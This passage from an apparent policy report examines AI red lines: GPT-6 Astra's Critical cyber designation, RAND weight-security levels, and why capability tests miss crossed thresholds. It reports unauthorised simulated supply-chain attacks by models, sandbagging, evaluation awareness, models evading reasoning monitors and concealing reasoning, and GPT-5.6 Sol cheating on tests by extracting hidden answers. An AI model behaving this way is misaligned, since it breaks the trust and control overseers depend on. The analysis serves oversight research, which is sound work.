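OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and withheld the products' names, since some systems might still lack the fixes.

Benchmark scores added less evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test built from known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a newer version from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days it found during the test.

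The evidence from outside OpenAI was more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experts may have succeeded because they ran more copies of the model for longer, or because they chose easier targets.

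On a strict reading of the definition, the designation went further than the evidence. The definition refers to many hardened systems, while OpenAI's detailed account of its experiments covers one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have cited this gap to argue that the threshold had not been crossed. Instead, it treated success on two very well-protected targets as a sign that Astra could break into others, which is sensible if each further test takes days and could produce another dangerous exploit.

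### Release with restrictions

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, calls Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the advanced cyber functions and planned to add vetted defenders later.

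Several safeguards apply to everyone else. The model refused 91.5 percent of prohibited cyber requests in tests that tried to trick it, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other software screens conversations for misuse, and OpenAI can restrict or ban suspicious accounts. A further system looks for actions the user did not authorise. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned these checks could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

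Safeguards against malicious users may not stop Astra from launching an attack that nobody asked for. OpenAI tested for this behavior by giving models very hard tasks and a decoy system, called a honeypot, that they could attack as a shortcut. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoy in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none.

AISI tested whether Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through outside software the target relies on. It gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. The whole environment was simulated, with other AI models producing the responses, so no real system was at risk. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out such attacks without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*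 (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 percent of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests ran with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

OpenAI's system card reports a lower rate for AISI's test, 12 percent (60 of 499 runs), when the instructions did not mention internet access. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the rate fell to 2 of 500 runs. Different runs or scoring may explain the gap between 12 and 29 percent. The drop with more explicit instructions is encouraging because developers can easily write clearer ones, but users will often fail to forbid something they never expected. Astra also frequently considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI could not yet tell how much that influenced its actions. The rates therefore can't be treated as forecasts of how the released model behaves with its safeguards on.

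### What the policy had promised

When a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI's policy requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development as well as after release. For cyber, the policy also commits the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that fell short of its new rules and continued the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its policy required, but the policy calls for a halt.

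OpenAI can reasonably argue that it kept its promise and acted earlier than it had to. On 7 August, when it announced new controls along with its doubts, it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. By the time it made the designation, it could argue that it had already specified the safeguards and that the condition for a halt no longer applied.

The 2025 policy contained no Critical standard, so there was nothing to check the new controls against. OpenAI wrote the standard after its test results had caused alarm, decided for itself that Astra met it, and published only a summary of the report behind that decision. A promise to halt until safeguards exist is only as strict as the safeguards it requires, and a company under commercial pressure has good reason to specify ones it can meet within weeks. The commitment would have been much easier to judge if OpenAI had published the standard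 before any model came close to the Critical threshold.

OpenAI was also revising the rule while applying it because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late October, Help Net Security reported that GPT-6.1 Terra had also met the Critical cyber threshold. Critical is the highest level on OpenAI's scale, so its policy has no further threshold for a later model that is much more dangerous than Astra.

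## Security requirements for model weights

In August 2026 OpenAI tightened the protection of GPT-6 Astra's weights, and the next month it limited who could use the model's cyber abilities. These limits depend on keeping the weights secure, because OpenAI can refuse a request, screen a conversation or ban an account only while Astra runs on computers that OpenAI controls. Someone who stole the weights could run the model elsewhere without these safeguards.

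A stolen copy of Astra would still refuse the requests OpenAI trained it to refuse, but the thief could remove that behavior with further training, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. The result would be closer to the version OpenAI reserves for vetted defenders than to the ordinary one. The developer can withdraw a release that goes badly, but it can't undo a theft because it has no way to recall the file from someone else's computer.

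*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research institute RAND (2024), shows how much money a thief would save by stealing a model. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4, and Google nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would save even more if the stolen model could do AI research, because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, attackers could use it to build stronger systems without first hiring a skilled workforce. Clymer and colleagues also worry that a model might copy itself out of the company, so defences against theft also help to enforce the IDAIS red line on self-copying.

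### A limit on training and keeping a model

Under the usual proposal, a developer may not train or keep a model above a given capability threshold without a given level of security. For example, a government might require the highest level on RAND's security scale for any model that can run the whole AI research loop by itself.

The rule has to cover training because valuable weights exist long before release. Developers save copies throughout a training run, and a copy from the last week is nearly as useful as the finished model. The rule also has to cover keeping weights, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. If a model turned out to be over the threshold, its developer would have to meet the required security level or delete the weights.

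Secure buildings and hardware take years to prepare, while a training run takes months, so a developer has to start work on security well before it has a dangerous model. Clymer and colleagues want strong protection in place by the time AI agents are able to reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people and using less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run. They estimate that most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

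Security is also harder to measure than capability. A tester can count how often a model copies itself, but a company that has never detected a theft may have good defences or may be failing to notice thefts.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including password cracking, bribery of employees and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five categories by the resources behind an operation, then defined a security level for each category. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

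| Level | Attackers the developer must withstand | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, records of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights only on servers, encryption when weights move, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and the developer's own employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
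| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can each run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

The number of layers matters because an attacker has to get through all of them. Suppose an attacker has a one in three chance of defeating any single layer. If the layers are independent, the chance of defeating two is one in nine, the chance of defeating four is one in 81, and the chance of defeating eight is about one in 6,600. But if a researcher carelessly leaves a second copy of the weights on an ordinary server, the attacker can take that copy without defeating any of the eight layers.

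RAND also defines its security levels in terms of likelihood. A developer at SL4 can "likely" thwart most standard state operations, while one at SL5 could only "plausibly" claim to thwart most top-priority ones. If a developer faced 20 operations in a year and each had a 2 percent chance of success, it would have about a one in three chance of losing its weights that year.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND therefore describes its lists as guidance, not a compliance standard. If a red line required SL4, an auditor could confirm that a company had taken every measure on the list, but experts would still disagree about whether those measures would stop the attackers SL4 is meant to stop.

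### What others have built on the scale

The most detailed work since then concerns SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of engineers and strategists drafting a technical standard and a plan for reaching it. The group began work in March 2025, and its wider technical track has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI companies. The task force wants developers to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

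*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) was first published as a draft in March. It builds on a catalogue of security controls that the US government already uses, and concentrates on what developers must start years ahead, such as buildings and chips. It considers attacks equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and techniques well ahead of public knowledge. It mainly addresses the case of a company close to fully automating AI research.

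The draft leaves some large problems open. Private companies may be unable to vet their staff well enough without government help. Nobody yet has a reliable way to detect training data that a skilled attacker has tampered with. The draft also treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat but contains no measures specific to one, which is a notable gap after the Hugging Face incident.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* sets out five security levels for research ideas, similar to those for model weights. Ideas are harder to protect because an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation. RAND has also studied how regulators enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and found that success depends on capable institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance and means of enforcement. Of these, the scale for model weights provides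 only a rough version of the requirements.

### What levels developers meet in 2026

In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, a leader of the SL5 Task Force noted that the level each developer meets isn't public. She added that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to scale this back. A company that allowed this would not meet even SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers.

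It is very unlikely that any developer meets SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it, and two years later the task force was still drafting the standard. It is harder to judge from outside whether developers meet the levels between SL2 and SL4. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Alper) reported in autumn 2026 that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, had written to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask how they protected their weights and what attempts at theft they knew of. If someone in his position has to ask, a government would struggle to enforce a red line based on security levels unless developers had a new duty to report them.

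### How the main defences work

If fewer people have access to the weights, attackers have fewer people to bribe, threaten or impersonate. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Letting staff use a model without being able to read its weights would resolve much of the dispute. For example, a researcher can test a model on 10,000 mathematics questions by sending them to a program that returns the answers, without needing to open the weights file.

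Developers can encrypt model weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate anything, and someone who controls the rest of the computer may then be able to read them. With encryption in use, which engineers call confidential computing, the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read. In 2024 RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, though it wasn't ready for production. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the protection depends partly on a separate processor, and chip makers don't promise that it will withstand a physical attack. New chip designs take years, so developers have to ask for better protection long before they need it.

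Isolating the hardware that holds model weights gives attackers fewer ways to reach them. The SL5 draft puts the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", groups of computers inside a network with no outside connection. Only approved and signed code can run there, and each enclave must fit in one building. Training one model across several sites would be hard because large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives. Researchers would do most of their other work, including experiments by less sensitive models, outside the enclaves.

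### Limits on outgoing data

The last defence limits how much data can leave the enclave each day, which slows theft because the weights are so large. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If hardware lets out only 1 gigabyte a day, a thief needs 1,000 days to get the whole model out, even if nobody notices. At 100 gigabytes a day, the thief needs 10 days. Developers can often store a model at half a byte per parameter with some loss of quality, and a thief who accepted that loss would need half as long.

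| Daily limit | One byte per parameter | Half a byte per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 1,000 days | 500 days |
| 100 gigabytes | 10 days | 5 days |

A limit of 1 gigabyte gives the security team a long time to catch the thief, and after 1,000 days the stolen model would be far behind the frontier. It could still be dangerous, since a model that can help make a weapon doesn't lose that ability with age. A limit of 100 gigabytes gives little protection against an intruder who can stay hidden for two weeks, and many state intrusions go undetected for years.

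Limiting output is difficult because useful work also produces data. The workforce of 10,000 AI researchers in Lermen's example writes nearly a trillion tokens a day. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 3.5 terabytes, enough to hide more than three full copies of the weights. A limit of 1 gigabyte would let out only about one part in 3,500 of that text. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping most of the text inside the enclave by removing the model's intermediate reasoning, combining results, or sending out only experiment plans for weaker models to carry out. They acknowledge that the method fails if the necessary output is not much smaller than the weights.

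This explains why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about these limits. Some called them very useful, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both views can be right for different models. A small daily limit suits a model that a company uses only for its own research, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users sends out far too much text for a small limit to work. Anthropic introduced an early version of such limits in May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4.

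### Company policies and the European code

Google DeepMind links its thresholds most directly to RAND's scale. The 2025 version of its framework recommends SL2 for the first biological and cyber thresholds, SL3 for models that accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that automate it. It therefore recommends stricter security for the ability to build better AI than for the ability to help with weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its own standard for models at the High level, listing kinds of control, such as layered defences and restricted access, without tying them to a RAND level. An auditor can therefore check DeepMind's promise against a published list, while OpenAI has more freedom to decide which controls are enough.

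Like RAND's SL3, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers criminal groups and industrial spies but not the most capable states. Shortly before applying the standard in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its coverage of insiders to exclude employees who have or can request lasting access to systems that process weights. SL3 includes insider threats, and the excluded employees are the ones best placed to steal a model. The change made the standard easier to meet and removed much of what separates SL3 from SL2.

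The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, went through a similar change. A March 2025 draft would have required at least SL3. Under the final July 2025 text, each signatory defines its own security goal, which must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers. Signatories must protect a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them, so the code covers keeping a model as well as releasing it. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download.

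None of these texts commits a developer to SL5, which the task force designed for a company approaching automated AI research. The highest level that any of them names is SL4, also for automated AI research.

### Whether China is already taking weights

After the US elections of November 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk for the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, said it was "entirely possible" that the Chinese government could steal weights from US companies and was already doing so. He thought this could give the Chinese government fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. He made the claim in passing and offered no evidence.

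Public evidence shows that China has a motive to steal model weights and probably the means. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* reports one European agency's estimate that the Chinese state has around 600,000 people working on intelligence and security, and describes chips and AI as its most prized targets. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* reports that Google's threat researchers warned in September that hackers were increasingly going after AI companies and that weights were a high-value target. The warning concerned hackers with a range of motives and was not specific to China.

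NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked at both companies and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, was "90% sure" that Chinese spies had infiltrated them. He said the companies do little vetting compared with defence contractors. His account of the vetting is somewhat credible because he went through it at both companies. His estimate about spies is a personal belief, and a spy at either company may not have access to the weights.

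No public source documents a theft of frontier weights by the Chinese state. Alper notes that few thefts of weights by anyone are known. RAND counted one or arguably two leaks of leading models, from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024, and neither is known to have been a state operation.

The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and many national security experts told RAND that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. The House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) November report on Chinese AI has a classified annex, so officials may know more than they have published.

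However, US agencies accuse Chinese companies of sending millions of requests to American models through hidden accounts to imitate them. A company that had the weights would have much less need to do this, so the accusation suggests that these companies did not have them. The Chinese government could still hold stolen weights without sharing them. The available evidence therefore gives much more support to Wiblin's claim that weights can be stolen than to his claim that they are being stolen.

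Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to fix the problem before they train more powerful models, and expects such measures to attract votes from both parties. The law would be justified even without proof of theft, just as a bank should repair a broken vault whether or not anyone has robbed it. But it would have to specify a security level. Requiring SL5 might force companies to stop training more powerful models until 2028 or later. They could probably resume much sooner under SL3, but a determined state could still break in. SL4 would be a reasonable compromise for a first law, with SL5 reserved for models that can automate AI research.

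Government help could let companies reach the top security level sooner. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach it, and RAND had already concluded that companies would probably need assistance from the national security community. Congress has so far paid more attention to stopping companies from copying models by querying them. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes a bill that would lead to sanctions on foreign companies that copy American models this way. The bill would not require American companies to protect their weights.

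### Cost and delay

Many developers would find SL5 painful. Under the draft standard, staff in secure areas could not use wireless devices, cameras or video calls, and nobody could run new code next to the weights until colleagues had tested and signed it. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these, which significantly hurt productivity and culture.

Whether the security rules are worth the delay they cause depends partly on how likely a theft is. Suppose the rules make research take 10 percent longer, so that a company completes about 10.9 months of work in a year and loses 1.1 months. If the company is six and a half months ahead of its foreign rivals, a theft could erase that lead. Judged by the lead alone, the rules are worthwhile if they cut the yearly chance of theft by at least 17 percentage points or so. A smaller cut would be enough if we also count the harm that a thief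 could do with the model.

The delay before SL5 is ready is a more serious problem than its cost, because models may gain the capability first. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for dramatically faster AI research, and the task force's target is at least a year away. A government could hold back the most capable models until security catches up, as the proposed rule would do, or accept SL4 for a limited time. Accepting SL4 is easier to agree on, but it leaves the most valuable models exposed to the most capable states when those states want them most.

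### Open-weight models

Guarding a model's weights may achieve less if anyone can download a similar model a few months later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, trailed the best models by about three months on average. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models, most of which are open-weight, about six and a half months behind the best American ones.

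A few months can still be valuable because they give defenders a head start, as restricting access to a model's cyber functions does. Models also change a lot in that time. AISI estimated that the length of tasks they can complete doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, a model six and a half months ahead can complete tasks nearly three times as long.

Weight security can't work as a red line by itself, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, guarding the remaining copies achieves nothing. If governments decide that a capability is too dangerous to leave open to theft, they must also stop developers, including those in other countries, from publishing models that have it. Otherwise the rule delays access by only the few months it takes an open model to catch up. The European code's exemption reflects this reasoning by dropping the security duty for models that public ones have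 already overtaken.

### Imitation from outputs

Competitors can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of industrial-scale distillation. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests. CNN reports that Anthropic separately alleged that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

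The Chinese embassy rejected the agencies' accusations as a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee nevertheless concluded that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities taken this way.

Limits on outgoing data do almost nothing against distillation. Five billion tokens take up about 20 gigabytes, or 2 percent of a one-terabyte model, and the developer sends them out on purpose as answers to customers. The agencies recommend checking customers' identities and watching for accounts that run around the clock. Companies can also give suspected imitators vaguer answers or quietly switch them to a weaker model, although a legitimate customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

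Imitating a model through its outputs is still less useful than stealing its weights. The imitator has to pay for its own training run and gets a model that resembles the original only on the kinds of question it asked. It also can't easily learn what the developer's filters block, or anything from a model kept for internal use. Weight security therefore matters most for unreleased models, which include the ones most likely to automate AI research.

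### Secrecy and outside checks

Strong security could make a company harder to supervise. RAND's measures for SL4 include keeping details of the security system secret and prioritizing leak prevention over other goals. A company could cite secrecy or the risk of leaks to turn away an evaluator or discourage an employee from reporting a problem. Anthropic has already withheld much of METR's evidence on automated research on the grounds that competitors could use it.

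Most of the conflict between security and outside evaluation is avoidable, because evaluators rarely need a copy of the weights. They can test the model inside the secure area, through the same restricted software that employees use, and take out only their conclusions, which are small enough to pass even a strict limit on outgoing data. If the company limits access to 30 people, it can give two of the places to outsiders. The remaining dispute is over who decides which findings are too sensitive to publish. If the company decides alone, it can hide an embarrassing result as easily as a dangerous one, so a rule that requires high security should give that decision to someone outside the company.

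## Why tests can miss a crossed threshold

A rule that requires a developer to guard a model's weights or stop using the model takes effect only when somebody finds that the model has crossed the threshold. Testers can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. A model that copies itself to an outside computer once has the ability, but a model that fails a hundred times may have it too, because the testers may have given it the wrong tools, too little time or a poorly worded instruction.

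A model with a true success rate of 3 percent has less than a 5 percent chance of failing a hundred times in a row. A hundred failures are therefore good evidence that the model is under a limit of 5 in 100, provided the attempts resemble what a determined user would do. But another thousand attempts with the same bad instruction would not show how the model performs with a better one. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI treats its results as a minimum and thinks the models can probably do more.

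Testers call a missed crossing a false negative and a false alarm a false positive.

### Weak elicitation and later tools

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability in a test through tools, prompting or further training, and it can change a score greatly. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. It scored 99.9 percent with a different harness that rival developers can't use, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. If a red line had been set at 80 percent, the choice of harness would have determined whether Astra's score crossed it.

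A test can also miss a capability if its time limit is too short. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, in all 12 attempts, but the median run took about 15 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 10 hours, it would have recorded at least half as failures.

Good elicitation takes work. METR first tries a model on a small practice set of tasks, where it chooses a suitable harness and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. But testers have much less time than users. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days to test it on five tasks, while customers have months to find better ways of using it. And a developer that must pause if its model crosses a line has little reason to spend another week looking for better instructions.

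A test result can also go out of date without any change to the model's weights. For example, a model that designs good experiments but can't run them might pass a test in June. If its developer gives it access to a cluster of chips in September, it can then do most steps of the research loop by itself. A rule that requires tests only for newly trained models wouldn't cover this change. The rule should also require a new test when a model gets new tools, more running time or permission to work alongside more copies of itself, as Astra could in OpenAI's browser experiment.

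### Deliberate underperformance and evaluation awareness

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Biology scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models fell slightly on some tests, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* raised sandbagging as a possible reason, though more as a general worry than a finding. Chance could also explain a small drop. Testers can check for sandbagging by briefly training the model on similar tasks. If its score jumps after a few examples, it probably had the ability all along. But outside testers often can't train the model.

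A model has to recognise a test in order to fail only when tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and researchers usually measure it by looking for signs in the model's written reasoning. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such signs at rates from 2 to 20.6 percent. These rates can leave out cases where a model recognises a test without saying so in its reasoning.

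Newer models seem better at recognizing when they are being tested. Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, according to a research note of 16 November 2026 listed in METR's *Notes*. They found that recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake. OpenAI also reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

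If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, how much this distorts the results depends on how often it recognises one. Suppose a model would copy itself without permission in 10 percent of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20 percent of its tests, testers will measure a rate of 8 percent, close to the true rate. If it recognises 90 percent, they will measure 1 percent, and the model will pass a 5 percent limit that it exceeds in real use.

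Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes thresholds based on behaviour less reliable than thresholds based on skill. A model that knows it is being tested may still do its best on a capability test. If it can tell capability tests from alignment tests, it could work hard on the capability tests and behave well only during the alignment tests.

Developers also read a model's written reasoning to catch deception, but this is becoming less reliable. In its November 2026 system card, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests. thezvi thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Business Standard, citing Axios, reports that some advanced unreleased models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning.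 That evidence is weaker because the sources are unnamed and outsiders can't examine the models.

Even a good test result can be hard to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it learned that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured because OpenAI had detected and reported these problems. It said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

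### Leaks, cheating and easy tasks

False positives have different causes. A model may have seen the answers in training, as OpenAI suspected after Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, or it may cheat. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer to one task. Its detected cheating rate was the highest METR had seen in any public model using the same harness.

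Cheating makes a score misleading, but a regulator shouldn't ignore the cheating itself. A model that breaks into the software that scores it may lack the skill the task was meant to measure, but it has shown some skill at hacking.

Finally, the test may be easier than the real task. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to differences METR acknowledges between its tasks and real work. In METR's tasks, software scores every answer, no other agents take part, careful use of a limited resource is required in only a few cases, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences.

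A false positive leads a developer to restrict a model unnecessarily. After several false alarms, people may also stop taking the threshold seriously.

### How METR computes a time horizon

The time horizon, which measures AI capability by task length, is one of the best-known measures of its kind. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), when OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. METR usually reports the horizon at a 50 percent success rate, and AISI also applies the measure to cyber tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the three steps of the calculation in detail.

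1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR relies on estimates instead.
2. The model attempts each task six times. Software and human reviewers look for cheating, which METR normally counts as failure.
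3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

We can write the curve as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50 percent horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the fraction is 1/2. Suppose h is two hours and k is 1. The model then succeeds at 67 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is only half an hour.

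A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time, on average, at tasks that take people two hours. This doesn't mean it can work unattended for two hours, since models usually finish faster than people. Success also varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore be below a limit on the average horizon and still complete a particular dangerous task every time.

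### The ceiling of the task suite

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to half. This requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR couldn't put a firm upper limit on its ability. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

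In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks were that long, so one more success or failure would change the score on those tasks by 20 percentage points. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

GPT-5.6 Sol added the problem of cheating. METR got three very different results from the same runs.

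| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that it is so high because discarding the cheating runs also removed data from some of the most informative tasks. If a red line had been set at 40 hours, a working week, Sol would have been below it under METR's usual scoring and above it under the other two methods.

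METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded from OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend in capabilities that Sol could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion was probably right, but relying on the trend would be least useful for a model that departs from it.

### Longer tasks and real work

METR has since added much longer tasks. It published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Timing people on such tasks is expensive. If three experts each spend 160 hours on one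 task, METR must pay for 480 hours of work to get a single figure.

For its update, METR also tested models' judgement, with worse results. The models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI agents also do much worse on companies' real work than their time horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to its September report, estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take people two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks that take four to eight hours, the figure was 35 percent. These results suggest a 50 percent horizon of two or three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's new suite. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra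 at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong tested six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons badly exaggerate what AI can do. Some of the gap between measured horizons and actual ability arises because METR times contractors who lack an employee's background, so a task that takes them 40 hours might take an insider far less. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and a research threshold based on METR's horizon alone could trigger too early. The objection is weaker for cyber thresholds, because breaking into a computer has a clear goal and the attacker can tell at once whether it worked.

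### The safety margin

Even an accurate test can miss a crossed threshold if a capability grows quickly between tests. If the capability doubles every 4 months and testers measure it every 6 months, it can grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. A model just below the warning level at one test could have a successor 2.8 times as capable by the next. For testers to get a warning before a successor crosses the red line, the warning level must be no higher than about 35 percent (1/2.8) of the red line.

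The table applies this to a red line at a time horizon of 40 hours.

| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Highest safe warning level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 34 hours |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 24 hours |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 14 hours |
| 12 months | 8 times | 5 hours |

These are the narrowest margins that would work. The developer also needs time to analyse the results and act on them, and the test may understate the model's ability. A fuller formula is

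warning level = red line / (m × 2^(T/D))

where D is the doubling time, T is the time between tests plus the time needed to respond, and m is the factor by which the test may understate the capability. With tests every 6 months and 2 months to respond, T is 8, and the warning level falls to 10 hours even if the test is perfect.

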